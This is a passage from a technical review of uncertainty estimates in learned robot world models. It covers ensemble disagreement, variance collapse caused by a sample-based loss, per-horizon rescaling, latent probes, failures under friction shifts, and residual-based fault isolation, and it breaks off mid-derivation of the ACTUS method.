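To measure how much sharing hurt, Singh trained five complete models from different starting weights and used them as an ensemble. At 100 steps, the ratio of error to width fell from 10.5 to 5.2, but the widths were still far too small. On a log scale, about 71% of the improvement came from wider disagreement and the rest from more accurate predictions.

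Separate trunks may not account for the whole gain, because the five models also had 3.5 times as many parameters as the shared version, and each was trained on its data in a different order. When Singh repeated the comparison with smaller models to equalise the parameter count, the gain was 1.8-fold, which was too small to confirm with the four held-out stretches in that test.

### Heads that all receive the average prediction

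The released evaluation code averages the five heads' predictions after each step and gives that average to all of them as the next input. This erases their differences at every step. For the cart, suppose that three members have learned velocity coefficients of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92, that the true value is 0.92, and that the cart coasts from v = 1:

| Step | Width if all receive the average | Width if each follows its own prediction | Error of the averaged forecast |
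|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.011 | 0.054 | 0.069 |

When all ensemble members receive the average prediction as their next input, their disagreement shrinks as the cart slows, even though the error more than triples. The width grows with the error if each member instead continues from its own prediction. One version of PETS already does this by keeping each particle with the same network for the whole rollout.

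Singh ran both kinds of rollout and measured coverage at one width over 100 steps:

| Ensemble | Stretches | All receive the average | Each follows its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 20, possibly seen in training | 4.6% | 33% |
| New models, five heads on one trunk | 4, held out | 8.2% | 46% |
| Five separately trained models | 4, held out | 15.3% | 60% |

Letting each member follow its own predictions helped in every case. For the released model, it closed about three quarters of the gap between width and error, again on a log scale. Coverage in the bottom row is closest to the 68% target, but it is based on only four stretches from two episodes. When Singh held out each of the ten episodes in turn, for a total of 20 stretches, coverage was 42% for heads on one trunk and 48% for ensembles of three separate models.

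These figures apply to the released code for evaluating the model. During controller training, the released code assigns one head to each imagined robot for the whole rollout, an arrangement Singh did not test.

### Why each head's own variance collapses

The collapse follows from the loss function. The released code doesn't score the predicted mean and variance with the likelihood loss. It draws a random sample from the predicted Gaussian and takes the squared error of that sample. If ε is a random draw from a standard Gaussian, the sample is μ + σε, and its squared error is

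(μ + σε − y)² = (μ − y)² + 2(μ − y)σε + σ²ε²

The average of ε is 0 and the average of ε² is 1, so the expected loss is

(μ − y)² + σ²

The variance only adds to the expected loss, so a width of σ = 0 is best whatever the data. If a head's prediction of the cart's next velocity is off by 0.2, the expected loss is 0.08 at a width of 0.2, 0.05 at 0.1 and 0.04 at zero. The likelihood loss is instead lowest at a width of 0.2.

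A lower bound on the variance might have stopped the collapse. In PETS, the upper and lower bounds are independent, and a penalty on the distance between them pushes the lower one up. RWM-U's code defines the upper bound as the lower bound plus a learned gap, and penalises only the gap. Because nothing keeps the lower bound from falling, training lowers it along with the variance.

In the released model, the heads' own widths are 1,827 times smaller than the error one step ahead and 11,683 times smaller over 100 steps. The robot data alone can't show whether this is because the robot has almost no noise, as Li and colleagues suggest, or because the loss removed the variance. To distinguish these explanations, Singh used artificial data with known noise that was 25 times larger at some inputs than at others. With the released loss, the same type of output head gave widths that were about 22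 times too small and varied by only 0.3% across the inputs. With the likelihood loss, the typical width was 0.98 times the true noise.

Few other projects are likely to have this fault. Singh looked at 13 public code bases, and ten had this kind of bounded variance. Nine of the ten trained it only with the likelihood loss, and the tenth offered the squared error of a sample as an option.

### A repaired variance that barely moves

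Changing the loss restored the overall size of the variance much better than its pattern across the inputs. Even on the artificial data, where the true noise varied by a factor of 25, the widths from the likelihood loss varied by a factor of only 1.02 to 3.67, depending on the random starting weights.

On the robot data, the repaired widths were almost constant. Singh compared three ways of training on the four held-out stretches:

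| Training | Coefficient of variation | Coverage, 1 step | Coverage, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released loss, on the model's own predictions | 0.008 | 11.7% | 2.2% |
| Likelihood loss, on the model's own predictions | 0.006 | 42.8% | 9.8% |
| Released loss, on true states | 0.119 | 13.0% | 1.2% |

With the likelihood loss, a typical width differed from the average by less than 1%. Over the first eight steps of a rollout, the widths grew by 0.03% while the errors grew more than threefold. Coverage improved, but the widths are almost no help in predicting which predictions will be worse.

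The bottom row suggests that the constancy and the collapse have different causes. That model used the released loss, and its variance collapsed at the same rate, but its widths varied about 16 times as much as those of the top-row model. The two models differ in that the bottom one trained on true states and the top one on its own predictions. Singh proposes, but has not tested, that a model's own predictions cover a narrower range of inputs, which leaves the variance less to respond to.

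Ensemble disagreement varied far more, with a coefficient of variation of 0.38 to 0.40 in the new five-head models. It is the only one of RWM-U's two widths that could plausibly carry information about a shift.

### Rescaling the disagreement at each horizon

The disagreement ranks errors well, so a simple repair is to multiply it by a number that gives the right coverage. Singh fitted one multiplier per horizon on nine episodes, tested it on the tenth, and rotated until every episode had served as the test:

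| Steps ahead | Range of fitted multipliers | Coverage at one width | Coverage at two widths | Coverage at one width with a single multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3–6.8 | 68.6% | 86.3% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 10.4–12.4 | 68.4% | 85.1% | 50.6% |
| 32 | 16.4–18.8 | 68.3% | 84.5% | 37.1% |
| 100 | 28.9–31.9 | 68.2% | 83.5% | 26.5% |
| 368 | 40.3–43.0 | 68.2% | 83.6% | 21.2% |
| Target | | 68% | 95% | 68% |

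A separate multiplier for each horizon brings coverage at one width to its target, but a single multiplier for all horizons does so only at the first step. Coverage at two widths remains about ten percentage points too low. The errors include more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution would produce, and rescaling changes the width of the predicted distribution but not its shape.

The released model may have trained on these episodes, which would make the repair look better than it is. On episodes that the new models had never seen, most individual checks missed the target even though the pooled coverage met it. The multipliers also don't transfer well between models. When Singh swapped them between the released model and the new ones, coverage clearly changed by more than ten percentage points in 52 of 72 comparisons.

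Rescaling also can't make a width respond to a shift, because the multiplier cancels out of the widening ratio. If new friction leaves the velocity width at 0.01, a multiplier of 30 turns it into 0.30 with and without the friction. Singh's multipliers scale the widths of all 45 variables equally, so the order from widest to narrowest doesn't change.

### Results for separate variables

Most of these figures pool the 45 variables. The appendices of *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* break some of them down, but they give only spreads and counts and don't name the variables.

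The low coverage one step ahead is spread across many variables rather than concentrated in a few. Coverage for the middle half of the variables fell within a range of 10 percentage points, and the five worst variables accounted for well under half of the shortfall. This result is coarse because, with 20 stretches, each variable's coverage can only change in steps of 5 points.

A variable's width tended to be larger when its error was larger. One step ahead, the correlation between the two was positive for 44 of the 45 variables, with an average of 0.66. From 8 steps on, it was positive for all 45.

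The count of 45 is weaker evidence than it appears, because width and error both grow along a rollout and so correlate even when they come from different stretches. Singh paired widths with errors from different stretches to see how many positive correlations chance alone would produce. One step ahead, these mismatched pairs gave a positive correlation for about 15 variables on average, far fewer than the observed 44 (p = 0.006). Over 128 steps, they gave about 42, close to the observed 45. None of these results was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

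Both breakdowns follow one variable at a time across predictions, but localisation requires comparing variables within the same prediction. A model could pass the second check for every variable and still predict its largest width for a knee when a hip has the largest error. The variables are also unnamed, so the results can't show whether joint torques, for example, have worse widths than joint angles.

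### One gait on flat ground

All ten episodes show one simulated robot trotting on flat ground without falling. They differ mainly in the commanded speed and direction, with about twenty commands in total. A held-out episode therefore tests the model on new commands for a familiar gait. These data can test the size and ranking of the widths, but not whether the widths would grow on the right variables if the floor became slippery or a motor weakened.

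The second paper, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, did introduce different physics. Singh built a separate simulator of the robot and recorded six million steps in it, with half of the episodes under varied physical settings. Those recordings could be used to test whether uncertainty points to the state variables that a shift changes. But the results cover prediction errors, walking performance and one pooled disagreement score, which Singh measured while a trusted controller walked inside each learned model.

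That score did respond to changes in the model. Singh made 18 copies of the released model and trained each one a little further on the new data. The pooled disagreement ranked the original and its copies by how well controllers trained inside them could walk more accurately than the error at eight steps did. Singh cautions that the score may measure little more than how far each copy has moved from the original. The experiment also changes the model, not the robot's surroundings, so it doesn't show how one fixed model reacts to a shift.

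The shared trunk is a reason to doubt that RWM-U's uncertainty would point to the variables that a slippery floor changes. Its 32 steps of history would contain evidence of the slipping, but if the model has trained on only one kind of floor, training has put no more pressure on the trunk to encode friction than it did on Khan and Šiljak's model. The heads' predictions might still differ if a slip produced unusual joint speeds, though not necessarily for the variables that the slipping changes.

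## Does localisation survive when the state is a learned latent?

Each of RWM-U's widths describes its prediction of a named quantity. World models that work from camera images usually predict a latent state instead, and an operator can't learn anything about the robot from a wide prediction for component 17 of a latent. An ensemble's members might still disagree only about the quantity that a shift has changed, but a tester has to translate the latents back into physical variables to find out.

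### Reading physical variables from a latent

Suppose that a model of the cart stores velocity and battery temperature, on a common scale, as two mixed components:

z₁ = (v + c) / √2

z₂ = (v − c) / √2

In one situation, three ensemble members predict velocities of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and all predict a temperature of 0. In another, they all predict a velocity of 1.1 but predict temperatures of −0.1, 0 and 0.1.

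| Members disagree about | Predictions of z₁ | Predictions of z₂ | Width of z₁ | Width of z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 0.71, 0.78, 0.85 | 0.71, 0.78, 0.85 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Temperature | 0.71, 0.78, 0.85 | 0.85, 0.78, 0.71 | 0.058 | 0.058 |

The widths are identical in both situations, so we can't use them to tell which variable is uncertain. We can tell only by checking whether members with a high z₁ also have a high z₂.

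A probe can recover it. A probe is a small regressor from latents to physical variables, trained on a simulator's true states. For the cart, it would learn that v = (z₁ + z₂) / √2. If ẑₘ is the latent that member m predicts and qᵢ is the probe for variable i, then

width of variable i = standard deviation over m of qᵢ(ẑₘ)

This gives a width of 0.082 for velocity and 0 for temperature when the members disagree about velocity, and the reverse when they disagree about temperature.

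None of the latent-model experiments below reports widths in this way. Several use a probe or a decoder to measure physical error, but all of them reduce the model's uncertainty to one number per prediction. They can show whether overall uncertainty rises when a physical prediction goes wrong, but not whether it rises on the right variable.

### What a probe can miss

Sometimes the latent barely contains the variable a tester wants to read. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, trained a separate probe for each physical coordinate of a pendulum, a cart-pole and a two-jointed arm. They tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 (which uses rewards to shape its latent) and LeWorldModel (which learns from video without rewards). Velocity estimates were repeatedly poor when the models learned from images. This is a problem for friction tests, because velocity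 is the variable that friction affects.

A model can have a good probe score and still predict badly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used a perfect cart-pole simulator as the world model and added noise to its transitions. The probes still explained all the variation in the physical state, but rollouts and planning got worse.

A model can also encode a variable but predict its effect wrongly. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot finger that pushes objects with hidden mass, drag and stiffness. They trained one model with extra targets that made these properties easier to read from its latent. A probe recovered drag almost perfectly from that latent while an object was gliding, yet the model predicted longer glides for objects with more drag. In another model, drag was much harder to read with a linear probe, but the predicted glides shortened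 with drag at 1.04 times the true rate. On a block-pushing task, *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) found that probe scores for four models differed by less than 0.03, while the models' success rates ranged from 49% to 93%.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) therefore applies two checks before attributing a wrong prediction to a model's dynamics. The probe must recover the variable from the latents of real observations, and it must detect the real effect of an action at the real end state. Where the probe is attached also matters. Of six internal quantities tested in DreamerV3, only the raw scores that define a probability distribution over latents passed the first check at all four training checkpoints. The latent drawn from that distribution, which a rollout uses as its next input, failed it at all four.

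Three LeWorldModel checkpoints, trained on a simulated running robot, passed both checks for torso speed. Vakalis then compared the effects each model predicted for actions over five steps with the real effects. The predicted change in the latent as a whole was close in direction to the real change, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. But the predicted change in the part that encodes torso speed was almost unrelated to the real change and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large, so predicting no effect on torso speed would have been more accurate.

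An overall latent error would hide this localised error, and so would a single uncertainty number that matched the overall error. The error was less severe in five PreJEPA models, which learn dynamics on top of a fixed image encoder. They predicted effects on torso speed that were too small but not wildly wrong.

### Three predictors and a slippery floor

Khan and Šiljak ran the most direct test of whether a latent ensemble responds to changed physics. They used DINO-WM, a world model that also has a fixed, general-purpose image encoder. Its predictor receives three frames of image features, along with the pusher's position and velocity and the action in each frame. It can get the block's position and motion only from the images. Because the predictor outputs a single latent and no variance, Khan and Šiljak trained three and used the disagreement among the predictors as the uncertainty estimate.

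Their probe reads the positions of the pusher and the block, and the block's angle. On held-out recordings it located the block to within 2.7 pixels on average, in a frame 512 pixels wide where the block is 120 pixels across. All the shift tests predicted one step ahead from the last three real frames, since a change that happens after the input ends cannot affect a prediction. Each ratio below compares a changed run with its unchanged pair:

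| Change | Physical error | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| Friction between pusher and block raised from 0 to 2 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| 80-pixel shove, before it enters the input | 11.2 | 1.00 |
| New lighting | 1.04 | 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, the model predicted the block much less accurately, yet its members' predictions differed less than usual. Two steps after the shove, when the displaced block was fully inside the input, disagreement had dropped to 0.74 times its usual level. The error ratio of 1.04 for new lighting arose only because the probe was slightly less accurate on the relit images.

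An alarm based on this disagreement would go off less often in runs with the physical changes than in unchanged runs. With a threshold that 5% of unchanged runs exceed, it flagged 2% of runs on the slippery floor and 3% after the shove.

### Matching runs on motion

A slippery floor changes the rule governing the block's motion and how far the block moves, and disagreement depends on both. Across the runs, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the block's displacement. If a test doesn't account for displacement, an apparent response to friction could be a response to motion.

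Khan and Šiljak therefore compared only steps in which the block had moved about equally far. They sorted the steps into five groups by displacement and calculated the disagreement ratio in each:

| Displacement group | Disagreement on the slippery floor, relative to the normal floor |
|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.86 |
| Second | 0.68 |
| Third | 0.55 |
| Fourth | 0.60 |
| Largest | 0.64 |

On the slippery floor, disagreement fell in every group, while physical error rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.6 in the three groups with the most motion. The block travelled about twice as far there, so motion alone should have raised disagreement. Holding displacement fixed strengthened the rank correlation between the slippery floor and disagreement from −0.19 to −0.41.

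The same control removed an apparent finding from another experiment. When Khan and Šiljak set the friction between the pusher and the block to five levels, disagreement fell steadily as friction rose, to 0.82 times its baseline at the highest level. But higher friction also made the block move less. Among steps with similar displacement, the ratio at the highest friction was 0.93, and the correlation between friction and disagreement was very close to zero. Physical error also appeared to rise, but only because the probe had become less accurate. Khan and Šiljak do not count this experiment as evidence.

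### Removing the motion from the input

Disagreement didn't rise on the slippery floor, perhaps because the image features don't contain evidence of the change or because the predictors don't use it.

Khan and Šiljak trained a small classifier to tell changed runs from unchanged ones, using the same three-frame windows of image features that the world model receives. It scored 0.77 for the slippery floor and 1.00 for the lighting, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The features therefore contain evidence of the slippery floor, although the classifier may have recognised the different places the block reached rather than the friction itself. The encoder had probably lost much of the evidence of the change in contact friction, because the classifier scored only 0.60 there.

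The test of the predictors kept the current frame and the actions but replaced the two earlier frames. In the static version, both earlier frames were copies of the current one, so the history showed no motion. This removed a lot of information, because a block sliding on the slippery floor normally moves 46 pixels and turns 17 degrees across the three frames. In the swapped version, both earlier frames came from another run.

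Removing the motion made almost no difference. On the slippery floor, it lowered the latent error of the publicly released DINO-WM model by 2.5% and raised the errors of the three new predictors by 2% to 3%. The released model's median error in block position fell from 16.4 to 16.1 pixels. But swapped frames raised the latent error by 6% to 65% and disagreement by 24% to 28%. The predictors therefore use what the earlier frames show, but not how the block moved between them.

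A predictor that ignores the block's motion can't detect a slippery floor, because the floor's effect appears only in that motion. The training runs had a single level of friction, and Khan and Šiljak point out that the block moved only while the pusher touched it. The current frame and the action almost determined the next frame, so the predictor could predict well without measuring the block's speed.

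Khan and Šiljak also argue that a more varied ensemble wouldn't help, because its members, like heads on a shared trunk, can't disagree about evidence that none of them uses. This is convincing for members trained on the same data with the same encoder. It is less certain for members with different encoders, because one of them might learn to use motion. They list this as a test still to be run.

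The disagreement is measured over the whole latent, which represents 256 image patches, and the block occupies only a small part of the image. A larger fall elsewhere could therefore have hidden a rise in disagreement about the block on the slippery floor. However, disagreement about the block is unlikely to respond strongly to friction, because the predictions barely depend on motion. In the history test, removing the motion shifted the predicted block position by a median of only 0.5 to 0.7 pixels. Reading each member's prediction through the probe would settle the question directly.

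### When disagreement does rank the error

For one-step predictions in familiar conditions, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with physical error. The correlation was still 0.41 after Khan and Šiljak held the block's displacement fixed. Disagreement also identified the worst quarter of predictions with a score of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. These results show that disagreement can flag difficult predictions, but not that it can identify which variable is wrong in a given prediction.

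The correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15 of an imagined rollout, so disagreement is least informative for the long forecasts that a planner relies on. Starting from three real frames instead of one didn't improve the correlation at any horizon. Disagreement ranked latent error far better than physical error, so an evaluation done only in latent space would have made disagreement look more informative.

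The probe's own errors could in principle have produced these results. In the simulated runs used for the shift tests, its median error was 4.8 pixels even on real frames, compared with 7.9 for the model's predictions. Khan and Šiljak checked this by comparing the probe's reading of each prediction with its reading of the frame that actually arrived, which cancels any shared bias. The error ratio rose from 2.79 to 3.04 on the slippery floor and from 11.2 to 13.9 for the shove, but fell from 1.45 to 1.35 for the change in contact friction. Probe error therefore doesn't explain the main results.

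The small ensemble is a more serious limitation. It had only three predictors, each trained for about 5% as many steps as the released model, and their latent error on held-out data was more than twice the released model's. Better-trained members could disagree by different amounts, which would change how often an alarm goes off. The history test is better supported because the released model behaved the same way. But all the evidence comes from one task and one type of world model, in a simulator without randomness.

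### Rollouts that return to familiar states

Disagreement can also fail when the physics has not changed. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studies the recurrent state-space model, the latent model used in Dreamer agents. Its latent state combines a memory of past steps with a randomly sampled part. The model uses images to correct the latent when they are available, but an imagined rollout has none, so errors go uncorrected.

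Berger and colleagues trained models on four simulated tasks, which were swinging up a cart-pole and running or hopping with three robots. For each task, they did five training runs with a Gaussian latent and five with a categorical one. A separate ensemble of five networks predicted the next latent, and the disagreement among the networks served as the uncertainty estimate. To measure physical error, they trained a decoder alongside the world model to predict the robot's physical state from the latents. They then ran the same actions in the simulator and averaged the differences in body position.

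For every trained model, Berger and colleagues chose ten familiar starting states with low disagreement and ten unfamiliar ones with high disagreement, then ran ten 50-step rollouts from each state. From familiar starts, disagreement stayed low and steady while the physical error grew. From unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high but soon dropped to the familiar level, and the physical error still grew. When the model received a new image at every step, its predictions from unfamiliar starts improved instead. They report these results only as curves, without correlations or ratios, so the size of the mismatch between disagreement and error is hard to compare with other studies.

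They attribute the drop to an attractor effect, in which the latent moves back towards regions that the training data covered well. For example, suppose the cart's model has trained on speeds up to 2 and starts from a speed of 5. The real cart coasts to 4.50 and then 4.05. If the latent model replaces the unfamiliar state with a familiar one, it might predict 2.0 and then 1.8. Its members agree because they have all trained on these speeds, but both predictions are off by more than 2.

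Some of the drop in disagreement would probably have occurred without an attractor. Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar starts because disagreement was high there, so it would tend to be lower at later steps. A trained controller may also steer a real robot back to familiar states. Neither explanation accounts for the growing physical error. The evidence for the attractor is weaker than the evidence for the mismatch because it comes from two-dimensional plots of selected rollouts. Berger and colleagues describe the attractor as an observation, not a definitive finding.

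The effect can also make the model overestimate a plan's reward. Across 5,000 imagined rollouts for each task and model version, the models predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. The familiar regions seem to coincide with successful behaviour, so when a rollout is drawn towards them, the model predicts reward that the robot would not receive. A penalty based on disagreement would do little to correct this, because disagreement is low in those regions.

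Khan and Šiljak did not find an attractor in DINO-WM, where disagreement rose roughly linearly over 50 imagined steps from familiar data. But Berger and colleagues saw the drop after unfamiliar starts, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. The DINO-WM rollouts with unfamiliar actions are a closer match. By step 10, their physical error was 2.6 times as high as in familiar rollouts, and their disagreement was 1.2 times as high. By step 50, their disagreement was lower than in familiar rollouts, which resembles the pattern in the recurrent models.

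Vakalis found partial signs of the same thing in PreJEPA. Imagined outcomes moved towards the training data and varied less than real ones, but they didn't meet all the criteria Vakalis had set in advance for an attractor.

*Biased Dreams* averages physical error over body positions and measures uncertainty as one number for the whole latent. The experiments therefore show a failure in the overall level of uncertainty, but not whether disagreement about a particular body part, such as a knee, fell while its error grew.

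### Evidence in favour of latent uncertainty

Vakalis gives the best evidence that disagreement can track prediction error in a latent model, and shows how much this depends on the data. When a controller trained for the task chose the actions, disagreement between the five PreJEPA models had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the error in the predicted image features. With random actions, the correlation was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. In a follow-up experiment, the correlation weakened as either the starting states or the actions became less familiar.

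Disagreement also ranked predictions by their final error in two other types of model, with a correlation of 0.78 for TD-MPC2 and 0.42 for LeWorldModel. Vakalis tried to improve on this by adding a measure of how far each latent lay from the training data. This had helped in PreJEPA, but it lowered the correlation to 0.76 in TD-MPC2 and 0.39 in LeWorldModel, so disagreement alone was the better default for a new model. All these correlations measure how well whole predictions were ranked by difficulty. The physics stayed the same, so they don't measure how well the ranking works under dynamics shift.

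Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, provide favourable evidence on a much larger scale. They trained a video world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and distinguished three ways in which it produces plausible but false video:

- The image encoder and decoder redraw an unfamiliar scene as a familiar one, for example by giving a new maze the walls of an old one.
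- The predicted video ignores the agent's actions.
- A long rollout drifts into impossible events, such as a ball reappearing in play after a goal.

They measured uncertainty with three signals that need no extra training. The round-trip residual is how much a predicted latent changes when the model decodes it to an image and encodes it again. Flow instability is how much a prediction changes during the refinement steps that produce it. Seed variance is how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise. Each signal's rank correlation with the quality of 9,000 held-out rollouts had a magnitude of about 0.80.

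The signals also respond to unfamiliar tasks. The round-trip residual averaged 1.3 on ten tasks from the training set and 3.9 on ten new ones. After the model had trained on 50 runs of each new task, chosen by a search for high residuals, the average on the new tasks fell to 1.1. Epistemic uncertainty should rise under input shift and fall after training on the new inputs, as the residual did here.

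The signals are much less successful at identifying which stage of the model has failed. Hansen and Wang scored how well each one picked out tasks with ignored actions and tasks with diverging scenes, again with 0.5 as chance:

| Signal | Ignored actions | Diverging scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
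| Amount of motion in the scene | 0.803 | 0.927 |

The round-trip residual is meant to detect errors in the encoder and decoder, but it was the best of the three signals at detecting ignored actions. All three rise for both kinds of failure, so a high value shows that something is wrong but not which part to repair.

Motion complicates this study too. The amount of motion alone detected diverging scenes almost as well as the three signals did, probably because of how Hansen and Wang define divergence. They count a scene as diverging if the model predicts it no better than repeating the last frame would, and repeating the last frame is nearly correct when little moves. They also divide each signal by the amount of motion, which makes it larger in still scenes, so part of each signal's score may come from the division. Comparing scenes with similar amounts of motion would show how much the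 signals add beyond motion.

The study locates failures by region of the state space, but it doesn't show which variable is unreliable within a given state. In maps of where an agent or object had been in four tasks, the round-trip residual was high in places that the training data rarely covered.

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar kind of localisation in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*. They trained four latent world models on a first-person maze, then opened a door to a sealed room. The room's walls had familiar textures, so only the layout was new. They scored how well each uncertainty estimate separated views of the new room from familiar views. A score below 0.5 means the new room appeared more familiar than the rest of the maze.

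| World model | Latent ensemble | The new estimate, called doubt |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| EMERALD | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| OC-STORM | 0.59 | 0.82 |

The latent ensemble, a set of small networks trained on the world model's features, worked well on one model and slightly better than chance on another, but its signal went in the wrong direction on the other two. An ensemble of complete DreamerV3 models did even worse, scoring 0.21. Wen and colleagues' doubt measure, which is designed to capture how much training experience supports a prediction rather than how spread out the prediction is, detected the new room in all four models.

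Wen and colleagues tested an agent that used its world model's uncertainty to turn back from unfamiliar places. It turned back 145 times, 143 of them inside a room they had changed, so the uncertainty located the change in the maze. But the model computes a separate uncertainty for each categorical variable in its latent state and then averages them, and none of those variables is labelled with a physical quantity.

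## Can observed prediction errors name what changed?

A residual is the difference between a prediction and the observation that follows. Because that observation comes from the changed world, a residual can contain evidence that the model's uncertainty estimate, made before the robot acts, lacks. However, it is available only after the robot acts, so it can't prevent the first mistake. In Khan and Šiljak's slippery-floor experiment, the prediction error for the block nearly tripled while ensemble disagreement fell. After Domberg and Schildbach altered a robot's elbow, the largest error was in the elbow's velocity.

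Control engineers have a standard method for diagnosing machines from residuals. Varga's *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) divides the task into fault detection, which establishes that a fault has occurred, and fault isolation, which locates it.

### Dividing each residual by its width

A residual of 0.2 may be alarming for one variable and ordinary for another, so the method first divides each variable's residual by its predicted standard deviation:

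zᵢ = rᵢ / σᵢ

If the errors are Gaussian and the widths are right, zᵢ lies outside ±2.576 in 1% of steps. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues, 2025) uses this threshold and computes the widths from an ensemble, with the same mixture formula that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use.

On the sticky track, with the cart coasting from v = 1, the model predicts a velocity of 0.90 but the sensor reads 0.70, while position and temperature match their predictions. The absolute residuals for position, velocity and temperature are (0, 0.2, 0). Dividing them by their widths of 0.05 gives (0, 4, 0), so only the velocity residual exceeds the threshold. An unchanged cart would produce a velocity residual this large about once in 16,000 steps.

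The threshold has to rise with the number of variables tested. If a tester applied the 1% test to 45 independent variables, at least one would exceed the threshold in 36% of ordinary steps. Dividing the 1% among the 45 variables raises the threshold to about 3.7, which the cart's velocity would still exceed.

### From a variable to a fault

The test identifies velocity as the variable with the surprising value, but several faults could have caused it. Engineers therefore list which residuals each known fault disturbs, in a table called a fault signature matrix. For the cart's one-step predictions, it might look like this:

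| Fault | Position | Velocity | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| New friction while the cart moves | No | Yes | No |
| Weak motor while it pushes | No | Yes | No |
| Failed battery cooling | No | No | Yes |
| Speed sensor offset, first faulty reading | No | Yes | No |
| Speed sensor offset, later readings | Yes | Yes | No |

*Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (2020) defines one fault as isolable from another if some residual responds to the first but not the second. The cart's pattern of (0, 4, 0) rules out the cooling fault. A weak motor can't explain it either, because the cart was coasting. But the pattern fits both new friction and a speed sensor that has just started to read 0.2 too low.

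The next step distinguishes the two explanations. In both cases the model predicts a speed of 0.63. If friction has changed, the sensor reads 0.49, a normalised residual of 2.8. If the sensor is faulty, the true speed is 0.81 but the sensor reads 0.61, so the velocity residual is only 0.02. The predicted position is also wrong by 0.02 in this case, but both errors are too small to exceed the threshold in a single step.

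Mohammadi and colleagues design their residuals so that different faults produce different patterns. They illustrate this with a system of three connected tanks and six possible faults. They find the smallest groups of equations that contain one more equation than unknowns. The extra equation in each group gives a residual that only faults within that group can affect. The neural networks that compute these residuals train only on fault-free data, so an operator doesn't need recordings of every fault.

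*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) uses the structure of a system to distinguish a false reading from a real change. Only a real change in a variable affects the variables that depend on it. If a reading conflicts with both its causes and its effects, one bad measurement is a simpler explanation than two simultaneous changes in the system. This reasoning fails for a variable that nothing else depends on. In the cart, no other variable depends on battery temperature, so a sudden jump in the reading could come from either the thermometer or the battery.

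Gradual faults are harder to isolate than abrupt ones. *Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation in Autonomous Nonlinear Systems* (2023) found that a neural estimator partly followed a smoothly growing sensor fault, which kept the residuals small. In one case the method detected the fault but couldn't isolate it. If the cart's speed sensor drifts upwards by 0.01 per step, the velocity residual also stays small, because the model takes each faulty reading as its next input. When the reading is 0.30 too high, the residual is only 0.04, less than one width. An abrupt offset of 0.30 would produce a residual of six widths.

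### How the wrong widths spoil the test

In practice, position and temperature would also have small random errors. Suppose that these are 0.04 each, while the velocity error is still 0.20:

| Widths of p, v and c | Normalised residuals | Variables above 2.576 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual: 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.8, 4, 0.8 | Velocity |
| Collapsed: 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 40, 200, 40 | All three |
| Collapsed on temperature only: 0.05, 0.05, 0.001 | 0.8, 4, 40 | Velocity and temperature |
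| Saturated: 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.2, 1, 0.2 | None |
| Correctly localised: 0.05, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.8, 1, 0.8 | None |

Collapsed widths make the test raise alarms all the time, even on the familiar track. If only one variable's width has collapsed, that variable also appears to have the most serious fault. Saturated widths suppress alarms, so the test misses the change in friction.

In the bottom row, the model's velocity width grows by the right amount, so an error of 0.20 is no longer surprising and this test also misses the friction. The change now shows up in the width instead of the residual. A monitor should therefore check both, or divide the residual by the variable's usual width on the familiar track. The usual width can come from recorded errors, so residual tests can work even with a model that outputs no uncertainty.

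Mohammadi and colleagues check the epistemic part of the width separately. If it exceeds a limit set from the training data, the system reports "out of range" and makes no diagnosis. Otherwise, a large residual indicates a fault and a small one leads to no conclusion. They are cautious because a false alarm in this kind of diagnosis can remove the true fault from the list of candidates, while a missed alarm removes none. The drawback is that the system makes no diagnosis whenever a shift makes the model's input unfamiliar.

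### Finding a change in actuation with a frozen model

When a world model predicts a latent, the components of its residual don't correspond to named variables. In *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, Li, Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by identifying a change in the robot's commands instead of a state variable. Their method, ACTUS, keeps the world model's weights fixed and searches for the distortion of the commands that would best explain the residual.

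The method considers a fixed family of distortions. For commands in a plane, these are a rotation, a change in overall strength, a change in the relative strength of the two axes, and a shear. For commands in three dimensions, they are a change in strength along each axis and a rotation about each axis.

For each kind of distortion, ACTUS computes how the model's prediction would move if the command changed slightly in that way. These directions form the columns of a matrix J. If δ lists the unknown sizes of the distortions and ε is the model's ordinary error, the residual, here the observation minus the prediction, is approximately

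r ≈ Jδ + ε

Let Σ be the covariance of the residuals in ordinary runs. ACTUS then computes two quantities at each step:

s = Jᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

F = Jᵀ Σ⁻¹ J

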